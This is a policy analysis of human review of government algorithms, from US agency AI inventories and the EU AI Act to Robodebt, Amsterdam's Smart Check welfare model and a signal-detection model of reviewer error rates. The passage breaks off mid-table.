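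NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and monitoring was still in development. The State Department listed no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had posted no update and did not reply to questions.

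Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives the broadest count. It found 445 high-impact uses among the more than 3,600 in the 2025 inventories, and more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information. Agencies began publishing the inventories in January, so the figure partly reflects work they still had to finish before the deadline. A missing field also does not prove that a safeguard is missing. But agencies had about two years to prepare, because the previous administration ordered similar safeguards in March 2024.

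Homeland Security's use of Mobile Fortify shows that the duty to discontinue can have little effect in practice. The department's immigration officers had been using the app, which identifies people by their faces and fingerprints, since May 2025. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported in January that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished the app's impact assessment and had no fail-safe or appeal process for it. The app was still in use when the April deadline passed.

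The department finally updated its inventory in July and filled in most of the missing fields. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that ICE had moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to pilot status, although it had been operational since September 2025, and had deleted the fields about its safeguards. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and had erased fields it had completed. Tom Bowman, of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, called the traveller identity tool perhaps the most troubling entry, because the agency had done the work and then removed the evidence.

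The same update reported that ICE had stopped using "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people awaiting immigration decisions from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. ICE also retired a résumé-screening tool that it had first deployed in January. The inventory does not show whether the deadline influenced either decision, though a deadline is meant to make agencies reconsider such tools.

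A later case shows why an agency should not be the only judge of what counts as high-impact. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. In September its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported. The agency's inventory also omitted a pilot it was running to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the agency accepted all the resulting recommendations. The pilot should have been easy to classify, because the memorandum's list of presumed high-impact uses includes loans and the detection of fraud against government services.

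### Human review as a way out of the rules

The managers' argument is common. In 2025, agencies across the government listed 110 uses that they had decided were not high-impact, although each belonged to a category presumed to be high-impact. In January, Homeland Security alone had 46 of these among its active uses, compared with 51 that it accepted as high-impact. Its usual reason was that the AI supported a decision and was not the principal basis for it.

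Brookings could match more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies kept a high-impact label on 85% of those they had classed as affecting rights or safety under the Biden rules. But 32 uses lost the label, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and in more than half of these cases the agency cited the "principal basis" test. Eight others gained it.

The test works poorly for systems that advise people. If an official makes the final decision, the agency can nearly always say that the official's judgment was the basis for it. To prevent this, the memorandum provides that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". But it does not explain how much influence an output must have to count as a principal basis. Friedler told FedScoop that this can be very hard to tell, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI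 is part of the decision-making process at all.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, issued guidance on AI in hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) complained that agencies might be losing efficiency and quality by not using AI. He advised them that several common uses, including screening résumés and summarising candidates, are generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting documents, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The guidance is OPM's view and not an official OMB determination, so each agency must still make and document its own decision.

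In Kupor's account, human oversight alone does not exempt a use of AI from being treated as high-impact. The exemption depends on where the reasons for the decision come from. If officials in practice approve outputs without looking at the underlying record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. Officials should cite specific evidence from the application, and restating the AI's rationale does not count. Agencies must also check samples of the AI's document summaries for accuracy, with particular attention to applicants whom a decision would remove from consideration.

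This guidance comes closer than any other American rule to a duty to substantiate, because it makes the quality of the review legally relevant. It also suggests a test, since the official is supposed to reach the same result from the source documents without the AI's help as with it. An agency could check this by giving a second official the same applications without the AI's summary or recommendation and comparing the decisions. The guidance does not require that comparison and relies instead on the documented workflow and the official's written reasons.

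Written reasons are weak evidence of independent judgment. An official who reads a recommendation to reject someone and then opens the file can easily find facts that support rejection, cite them accurately and believe that the judgment was independent. In *Loomis*, the main evidence that the risk score had not mattered was likewise the trial judge's own account.

The guidance also aims to cut the average time to hire to 80 days, among other goals, but this is in tension with the exemption, which depends on officials reading the whole application package. If 500 people apply for a job and each package takes ten minutes to read properly, officials need about 83 hours to read them all. AI can save some of that time by finding the right page, but the large savings come from not reading most of the files. An agency that skips those files loses the exemption only if someone notices.

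Misclassifying a use matters because M-25-21 requires no testing, impact assessment or monitoring for uses that are not high-impact. Other hiring rules still apply, such as those on accessibility and veterans' preference, but an agency that decides its review is independent no longer has to run the tests that might show otherwise. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology made a similar objection in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). He welcomed the clearer instructions but found it striking that a tool could recommend candidates, and so strongly influence who gets the job, yet be exempt from the minimum safeguards. He and Kupor both pointed out that a high-impact label does not bar an agency from using a tool.

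### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A benefits office that buys a fraud model is a deployer. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The high-risk list covers much of what worried Green, including systems for public benefits, policing, migration and the courts.

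Article 14 is unusual because it names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The provider must enable the people who oversee a system "to remain aware" of this possible tendency. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, describes this as apparently the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. During drafting, the European Parliament warned more bluntly that a person in the loop could not always correct a system's errors, and cited experiments in which people deferred to systems that were only meant to support them. The recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law's purpose, contain no such warning in the final text.

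Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias applies only to providers, when deployers should bear it instead or at least share it. The bias occurs in the deployer's offices, and its causes include the people involved, their motivation and how the organisation runs, as well as the design of the software.

The EU AI Act does not fully separate the duties of providers and deployers. Article 14 lets the provider identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use. A provider could therefore state in its instructions that a caseworker needs 15 minutes per file, and an agency that allowed five would break the law. But a provider that wants to sell to busy agencies has little reason to write such an instruction.

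Awareness is also a low standard, because people can know about automation bias and still show it. A provider could comply fully with this part of Article 14 without making any decision more accurate.

Laux and Ruschemeier also expect enforcement to be difficult. To prove that a reviewer over-relied on an output, a regulator needs to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many official decisions nobody can know that. This problem arises when a regulator judges a single decision after the fact. An agency that tests its reviewers in advance can avoid it by choosing cases whose right answers experts have already agreed on, so the difficulty of enforcement is a reason to require such tests.

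"Automation Bias in the AI Act" suggests that the technical standards accompanying the act should refer to current research on automation bias, and asks whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of mandating awareness of it. Standards are the easier route, because standard-setters can revise them as the research changes without reopening the act. But a reference to research would not achieve much alone. A standard that required providers to measure how often users follow wrong outputs, and to publish the result, would help more. Even then, the provider would not be testing the agency's own staff.

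The act sets a minimum number of reviewers for one kind of system, remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Two reviewers may catch more false matches than one, but they may make the same mistake if both see the same high similarity score. The act does not require anyone to check whether the second reviewer reduces errors.

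Article 27 also requires public bodies to complete an impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The agency must describe how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how it will implement human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the act, but does not have to wait for approval. The agency does not have to compare the system with staff working alone or address whether it should use the system at all. It only has to describe its human oversight, so a sentence naming the responsible team could suffice.

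The act also has a version of the "principal basis" problem. A system on the high-risk list is not treated as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system that prepares a file for an official may qualify. But the exception never applies to a system that profiles individuals, so one that scores a named person's risk of fraud remains high-risk however many officials check it. This makes the exception harder to abuse than the American one.

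A deployer that has reason to think a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Regulators can also order a system off the market, though each member state decides whether regulators may fine public bodies. None of this applies yet to the uses discussed here. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments adopted that year moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public authorities may have until August 2030 to comply for systems they already use.

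### Canada, Britain, Australia and New York

Canada's directive avoids the American loophole by covering technology that assists an official's judgment as well as technology that replaces it, so an agency cannot escape the rules by having a person make the decision. The department completes a questionnaire, which covers its reasons for automating, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, so human review is a consequence of a high rating and not a reason to lower it.

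Canadian departments must also test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes afterwards and, for systems above the lowest level, obtain a review from outside experts. Amendments have widened the directive and added detail, but it still does not require departments to test whether the officials who make the final decisions correct a model's bias against a group of applicants or add to it.

In British law, the rules for a decision depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision significantly affects someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If a person was meaningfully involved, these safeguards do not apply. The act also lets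 organisations make solely automated decisions more freely than before, unless they use sensitive data such as health records.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in its guidance that for human involvement to be "meaningful", reviewers must play an active part, weigh the recommendation against other information and have the authority and competence to reject it. Data protection law also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, so an agency that claims meaningful involvement should have evidence for it. This goes further than most regimes, but the evidence concerns what reviewers do and are allowed to do, so someone who reads every file carefully but is usually wrong to override the system would pass.

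Australia relies more on public disclosure. Its policy for the responsible use of AI in government requires agencies to publish statements about how they use AI, and in many of them, agencies say that staff review the AI's output. Agencies must also describe how they monitor the effectiveness of their AI. That description would be a natural place to report how well staff review works, but the policy does not require this. A second version of the policy, in effect since December 2025, adds impact assessments for some uses. The government's assessment form includes a question about alternatives without AI, so agencies have to consider them, whereas Article 27 of the AI Act does not mention such alternatives.

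New York's legislature came closer to a real duty in 2024 when it passed the LOADinG Act, which barred state agencies from using automated systems for decisions about benefits and rights without "meaningful human review". The act defined this as review by people who understand the system's risks and limits, are trained to use it and have the authority to change its decisions. The definition included no measure of the review's results. Agencies would also have had to assess each system's impact every two years and stop using any that produced biased outcomes. Amendments in early 2025 removed most of the act, leaving mainly a duty to disclose automated tools used in employment decisions, an inventory of the state's AI systems and some protections for public employees.

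## Making the case for using a system at all

An official who wants to use an algorithmic system should be able to answer five questions about it, in writing, before anyone discusses human review:

1. Is the use lawful, and is it a use the public permits at all?
2. How much individual discretion does the decision need?
3. Does the system predict the thing that matters, or a poor proxy for it?
4. How accurate and fair is it on this agency's own cases?
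5. Is it better than current practice, and better than a simpler reform?

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because a system that fails an early one needs no further study. A lawyer can often answer the first question in weeks, while the last two take months of testing. The order also stops agencies from answering every objection by pointing to human review, since even careful caseworkers cannot make an unlawful use lawful.

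### Lawful and permitted: the Robodebt scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed on the first question, whether the system should be used at all. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they actually earn in each fortnight. The department's software instead took the income an employer reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the period the employer gave, often the whole year. If the average for a fortnight was too high for the benefit paid, and the person did not explain the difference, the department demanded money back.

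Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in six months, loses the job and claims benefits for the other six months, truthfully declaring no income. Averaging spreads the earnings over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software infers undeclared income in the 13 fortnights on benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who advised the official inquiry, points out that students are especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not match.

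Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. In November 2014 a director in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The department's lawyers raised the same concern. Yet the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 said that the scheme needed no new legislation, and it did not mention averaging.

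According to the overview of the Royal Commission's report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people by late January 2017, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The government later agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

The lack of a human reviewer does not fully explain robodebt's failure. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. But the department also ran a manual version in 2015, in which staff handled the cases and still relied on the tax data when people did not respond. A reviewer who checked the software's averaging would usually have found the arithmetic correct.

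The Administrative Appeals Tribunal offered much stronger review than any caseworker could. Some of its members cancelled debts, ruling that averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but continued to use averaging.

Before 2015, compliance officers handled about 20,000 such discrepancies a year by reading the file, contacting the person and, if necessary, getting details of payments from the employer. Defenders of human review could argue that staff handled these cases properly, but the officers were collecting the evidence that the law requires, which is a different job from checking a debt that software has already calculated. To return to that approach, the department would have had to give up its method of calculating debts and most of the savings it expected from reviewing 866,857 cases cheaply.

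The evidence for the first question is therefore a legal opinion on the actual method of calculation, attached in full to the proposal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that new policy proposals state whether they need a change in the law, include any legal advice on that question and record whether the government's central legal office agrees with the advice. An official's summary is a poor substitute. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited that report against their critics.

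A use can also be lawful but unacceptable. Green draws "red lines" around predictive policing and police facial recognition. Where the law does not settle the matter, the agency should record who objects to the use in principle and explain why it disagrees with them.

### Discretion and trustworthiness

For uses that pass the first question, Green weighs how much discretion the decision needs against how trustworthy the algorithm is. A decision needs discretion when its goals are vague or in conflict and when nobody can reliably sort the cases in advance. Trustworthiness depends on the quality of the evidence, not on how staff feel about the software. Tests must show that the algorithm is accurate and fair at this task and that the outcome it predicts can be measured properly. The code, training data and development process must also be open to inspection. Decisions with higher stakes require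 stronger evidence.

The table gives Green's advice for each combination, with a real use added as an example.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, using the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit. Example: matching tax and welfare records to choose files for manual review, as Australia did before Robodebt | People decide alone. Example: COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, as in *Loomis* |
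| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely. Example: Amsterdam's advice tool for local tax relief, if its accuracy holds up | People decide, using the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit. Example: the child-protection score that Grimon and Mills tested |

Working out whether Australia overpaid someone in welfare benefits is mostly arithmetic once an officer knows the person's fortnightly earnings, but a mismatch between two databases does not prove a debt. Data matching was appropriate when it prompted an officer to investigate. Robodebt used the same data to decide whether people owed money, without any better evidence that the data could support those decisions.

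A criminal sentence has to balance punishment, public safety and the defendant's circumstances. COMPAS was secret and had not been validated in Wisconsin, so Green would advise keeping its risk scores out of sentencing. Child protection decisions need as much discretion, but Grimon and Mills's trial supports showing workers a score.

Amsterdam's tool advises on requests for relief from charges such as waste collection, which national law grants subject to conditions on income and assets. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, the software only advises approval, and staff handle all other requests as usual. Its mistakes should therefore cost the city a little money and applicants nothing, so weaker evidence is enough to justify using it. But the entry gives no accuracy figures, so the tool's place in the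 table is provisional.

Some uses fit the table badly. Matching a face to a photograph needs little discretion, so an accurate police system would fall in the automation cell, even though Green would ban it. The question about permitted uses therefore has to come first. Other decisions combine steps that need different amounts of discretion, and an agency should grade those steps separately. Working out someone's fortnightly earnings needs almost none, but deciding whether to pursue a sick person for a small debt from five years ago needs a lot. Green also treats the four cells as the extremes of a continuous scale, where the more discretion a decision needs, the more trustworthy the algorithm must be.

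Critics can object that nobody knows how to measure a need for discretion. An agency that wants to automate has a reason to call the work rule-following, and staff who fear for their jobs have a reason to call it judgment. One partial test is to have several experienced officers decide the same 50 files separately and write down their reasons. If they agree and cite the same rule, the need for discretion is probably low. Disagreement is harder to interpret because it may come from legitimate judgment or from inconsistency, which is a common reason for wanting an algorithm. The written reasons help to tell the two apart by showing whether officers weighed competing goals that the law allows or misread the same rule.

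This will produce only a rough grade, but that is enough for the table, because people make the decision by default in three of its four cells. A mistaken grade does the most damage when it leads an agency to put a decision in the fourth cell wrongly, so an agency in doubt should assume that the need for discretion is high.

### What the system actually predicts

A model can only learn from outcomes that someone has recorded, and these often differ from the outcome the agency cares about. The Allegheny tool, for example, uses a judge's removal order as a stand-in for serious harm. Some children suffer harm that no court hears about, and a removal also reflects how caseworkers and judges behave. Predicting removals more accurately would not fix either problem.

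Amsterdam faced the same difficulty with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, using a label that meant "worth investigating". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by investigative journalists, notes that the city admitted the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If staff had been harsher on one group, the model could learn to treat membership in that group as a sign of a faulty application.

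To answer the third question, an agency needs to define the outcome in writing and state who recorded it and why. It should also have two people independently label a sample of cases. If they often disagree, a model that closely matches the labels has mostly learned one person's habits.

### Accuracy and fairness on the agency's own cases

Smart Check was more careful than most such projects. It used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each fact about an applicant affects the score. The model used 15 facts, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, age, nationality or postcode. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. This mattered for honest applicants, because more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing,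 according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Leaving out nationality did not prevent bias. The first version of the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Whether it was biased against non-Dutch applicants in general depended on the measure. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But of the Dutch applicants it flagged, 39.6% did not warrant investigation, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. If groups differ in the share of applications that need investigating, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise every such measure.

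The city chose to equalise the first measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged, because needless investigations harm people. The choice was defensible, and the city made it openly. Its data scientists then reweighted the past cases used in training. Among cases labelled worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and they did the reverse for the other cases. The gap between the two nationality groups on the chosen measure almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests, the new version was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at spotting applications that deserved scrutiny.

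However, more than half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the city's ordinary caseload. This matters because the share of flags that are correct depends on how common faulty applications are. Suppose a model catches 80% of faulty applications and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. If half of 1,000 applications are faulty, it makes 500 flags, of which 400 (80%) are correct. If only 70 are faulty, the same model makes 242 flags, of which 56 (23%) are correct.

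The evidence should come from a recent, representative set of the agency's own cases. The agency should report results for each group and explain why it chose its fairness measure. It must also check its records. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group that requested impact assessments from ten municipalities, gives the example of a person who once had too many assets to qualify for a benefit but now has few enough. If the municipality has not updated its records, an otherwise sound algorithm will wrongly reject the person's application.

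### Better than current practice, and than a simpler reform

Amsterdam also tested its own caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. At that point, the adjusted model looked both fairer and more accurate than the staff.

The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. It had hoped to carry out fewer investigations and for a larger share of them to find problems. Instead, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying who should be investigated. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports argues that the cutoff score was probably too low, which the city could easily have fixed, but that the low cutoff does not readily explain the reversed bias. In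 November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, and the city had projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

Accounts of the pilot differ on whether a human reviewed the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center's story says one did, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison with caseworkers relies on earlier data, and a change in who was applying could explain part of the result.

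Still, the pilot served its purpose. Robodebt's managers, by contrast, went from a limited release covering about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week in September 2016 without properly evaluating either the pilot or the manual version.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, criticised the decision to stop because it sent the city back to a process it knew was biased. His criticism is fair, but it supports correcting the caseworkers' bias, not launching a model that had shown no improvement. The city promised a report on that bias but postponed it several times.

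Amsterdam was least convincing on why it needed an algorithm rather than simpler reforms. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates told the city in March 2022 to end the experiment, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The elected city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. One of its members later suggested that the money could have paid for staff to contact people personally. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

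An agency should estimate the cost of at least one such alternative before it builds anything. Some of Amsterdam's investigations ended with a request to correct paperwork. A clearer form or an early phone call might have prevented those investigations, and the city could have tested either one on a few hundred applications.

### When the vendor withholds the model or the data

Amsterdam built Smart Check itself and could inspect all of it, but many agencies buy software whose makers keep the code or training data secret. An agency can still test such a product on its own past cases. It should use cases from after the vendor finished training, because a model may do well on older ones only because it was trained on them. These tests measure accuracy and fairness, but they may not reveal that the vendor trained the model on a poor proxy.

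For that, the agency needs to know how the vendor made the product. The Knight Institute's *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?*, which covers models used in environmental and health regulation, recommends a detailed "provenance statement" when code or data are confidential. The statement would cover who developed the model and how, who reviewed it, and what conflicts of interest they had. An oversight body with full access could certify the statement, and the vendor could release anonymised samples of the data.

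Lighthouse Reports used another method in Amsterdam. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. A vendor could run outsiders' tests in the same way to protect a trade secret. The method is slow and requires outsiders to trust whoever runs the tests. When the city reran parts of its own analysis, it could not exactly reproduce its earlier results. Having a neutral third party run the tests would be safer.

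If a vendor refuses all of this, the agency cannot answer the third question and perhaps cannot answer the fourth. It should then buy from another vendor or go without a system. The agency has the most power to insist before it signs the contract.

### Signs of a weak justification

One warning sign is that an agency lists time saved as a system's only advantage. The entry for Amsterdam's tax relief tool describes a faster and simpler process with less work for staff, and repeats that an employee always makes the final decision, but it has no figures on how often the tool's advice is right. That omission may be tolerable for a tool that can only advise approval, but people who could lose benefit payments because of a tool mainly need to know how often it is right.

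An agency that doesn't compare a proposed system with its existing process can miss how well that process already works. Robodebt's planners expected to save A$1.1 billion by reviewing 866,857 past discrepancies. But staff had already been reviewing the 20,000 or so most promising files each year, and the Royal Commission thought those reviews had probably recovered most of the money.

Readers should also check which cases an accuracy figure comes from. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check, states that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats almost all groups more equally. Those claims come from tests before the pilot. The city dropped the model because of the pilot's results, but the claims were still in the entry when the city last changed it in September 2025, almost two years later.

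The most serious sign is an agency that knows of a defect and offers human review as the answer. For example, *Loomis* attached a warning about minority offenders to COMPAS scores, which leaves each judge to allow for a possible bias without being told by how much. Sometimes an agency does even less, as in the Dutch pilot described in Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*. The pilot used software to assign refugees to municipalities, and it went ahead although an internal report had warned that some variables clearly related to ethnicity and created a high risk of discrimination. An agency that relies on reviewers instead of repairing such a defect has to show that the reviewers catch it.

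## Turning the claim about human review into something measurable

An agency that says human review works may mean that review reduces errors, reduces bias, or gives people a hearing, reasons for the decision and an official who answers for it. Agencies often rely on a single sentence, such as "a trained officer checks every output", to support all three claims.

Bias and errors need separate tests, because human review can reduce the total number of errors while making decisions worse for one group. *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) treats reducing both as a single goal.

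### What each claim needs as evidence

The claims about errors and bias concern outcomes, so an agency can test them by comparing decisions with the right answers, both before and after human review. To test the claim about bias, it makes this comparison separately for each group.

Human review may not reduce bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals showed no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones. Green also cites studies in which American judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so the judges' discretion added to the disparity.

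The result of a bias test depends on the fairness measure, as it did with Amsterdam's welfare model. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore argues for choosing a measure before testing how well people detect unfair outputs. The choice also affects what reviewers should do. If the standard is equal error rates, they should correct mistakes equally well for every group, but if it is equal approval rates, they could improve the figures by approving people who do not qualify.

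An agency needs different evidence to show that people get a hearing, that they receive reasons, and that an official is responsible. The number of appeals is a poor measure of whether people get a hearing, because they may not know the procedure or may fear that using it will count against them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also checking whether people can use the procedure, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction, and whether a different person re-examines the case.

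To check the reasons officials give, an independent reader can compare a sample of decision letters with the files. Crootof and colleagues warn that an official who does not understand the basis for an output can do little more than rationalise it afterwards. They also cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Adding a person may therefore make a decision look more legitimate even if the reasons are bad, so a satisfaction survey cannot replace reading the letters.

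The evidence should show that an official responsible for a decision has the power, information, judgment and time to make it. An official who lacks these may be what Crootof and colleagues, borrowing a term, call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for results they could not change. Poland's employment service had this problem between 2014 and 2019, when it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Its advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An agency can find such problems by interviewing its reviewers confidentially.

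### The error rate after review

Three rates determine whether review lowers errors:

- The system error rate, *e*, is the share of all cases in which the system's output is wrong.
- The detection rate, *h*, is the share of those wrong outputs that reviewers correct.
- The false override rate, *f*, is the share of the system's correct outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones.

Errors after review come from two sources. Reviewers miss a share 1 − *h* of the system's errors, which leaves *e*(1 − *h*) of all cases wrong. They also spoil a share *f* of the correct outputs, which make up 1 − *e* of all cases. Adding the two gives the result:

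> Error rate after review = *e*(1 − *h*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

Review breaks even when the errors that reviewers correct, *he*, equal the errors that they create, *f*(1 − *e*). Solving for *f* gives the highest false override rate that an agency can tolerate before review does more harm than good:

> Break-even *f* = *he* / (1 − *e*)

If an agency makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions about benefits with a system that is wrong in 8% of cases, the system makes 800 errors. If reviewers correct 40% of those errors and wrongly override 3% of the 9,200 correct outputs, they fix 320 errors and introduce 276. Their 596 overrides leave 756 errors, so the error rate drops only from 8% to 7.56%.

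The break-even false override rate here is about 3.5%, so reviewers with a 3% rate reduce errors only slightly. If the agency buys a better system that is wrong in 1% of cases, the break-even rate falls to about 0.4%, because reviewers now see 99 correct outputs for every wrong one. If the reviewers' two rates stay the same, then in 10,000 cases they fix 40 errors and create 297, which raises the error rate from 1% to almost 3.6%. Evidence that review worked with an old system therefore doesn't show that it will work with the replacement, and an agency should repeat the test after a major upgrade.

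To calculate any of these rates, the agency needs to know the right answers. It can have experts decide a sample of cases afresh, or it can place test cases with known answers, called seeded cases, among a reviewer's ordinary work. Waiting to see what happens often fails because the true outcome is visible only for cases decided one way, a problem called selective labels. For example, if a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether the defendant would have fled.

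Published figures rarely allow this calculation. In Michigan, a system called MIDAS falsely accused people of unemployment fraud. Crootof and colleagues cite figures showing that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. This difference doesn't establish how much review helped, because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others to begin with, and the figures leave out any real fraud that reviewers dismissed. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination, even though many of the reviewed accusations had also been wrong.

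### Why override rates prove little

The benefit of human review is the number of errors reviewers fix minus the number they create. The number of overrides adds the two together, so it doesn't show whether review reduces errors. Agencies may be tempted to use it as evidence anyway, because they can count overrides without knowing which decisions were correct.

The 596 overrides in the example could therefore have lowered or raised the error rate. It would have fallen to about 4% if reviewers had fixed 500 errors and created 96, but risen to about 12% if they had fixed 100 and created 496. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends reading individual cases alongside such figures.

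An override rate of zero is more informative, since reviewers who never change an output cannot be correcting errors. A rate above zero is mainly useful as a warning. If it suddenly doubles, the agency should look at the cases to find out whether the system or the reviewers changed.

### Skill and readiness to override

Two reviewers can have different detection rates because one is better at spotting errors or because one overrides the algorithm more readily. Signal detection theory, a framework from statistics and psychology for decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates these two causes.

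Each output gives the reviewer an impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong outputs usually look more suspicious than correct ones, but the impressions overlap. The reviewer overrides when suspicion passes some threshold. Skill is the distance between the average impressions that wrong and correct outputs give, and readiness is where the reviewer sets the threshold. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas, which use *h* and *f* as follows:

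> Skill: *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)
>
> Threshold: *c* = −[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A higher *d′* means more skill, and a higher *c* means more reluctance to override.

Wixted illustrates the difference with a memory test. One person recognises 84% of the faces they saw earlier and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of new ones. Another recognises 98% but also claims to recognise half of the new faces. The first scores 84% correct and the second 74%. Both have a *d′* of 2.0, and the second person scores lower only because they are more willing to say yes.

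The benefits reviewers have a *d′* of about 1.63 and a *c* of about 1.07. The table shows what the theory predicts if their skill stays the same and only their readiness to override changes.

| Readiness to override | Detection rate | False override rate | Errors fixed | Errors created | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (*c* = 1.5) | 25% | 1.0% | 197 | 95 | 7.0% |
| As in the example (*c* = 1.07) | 40% | 3.0% | 320 | 276 | 7.56% |
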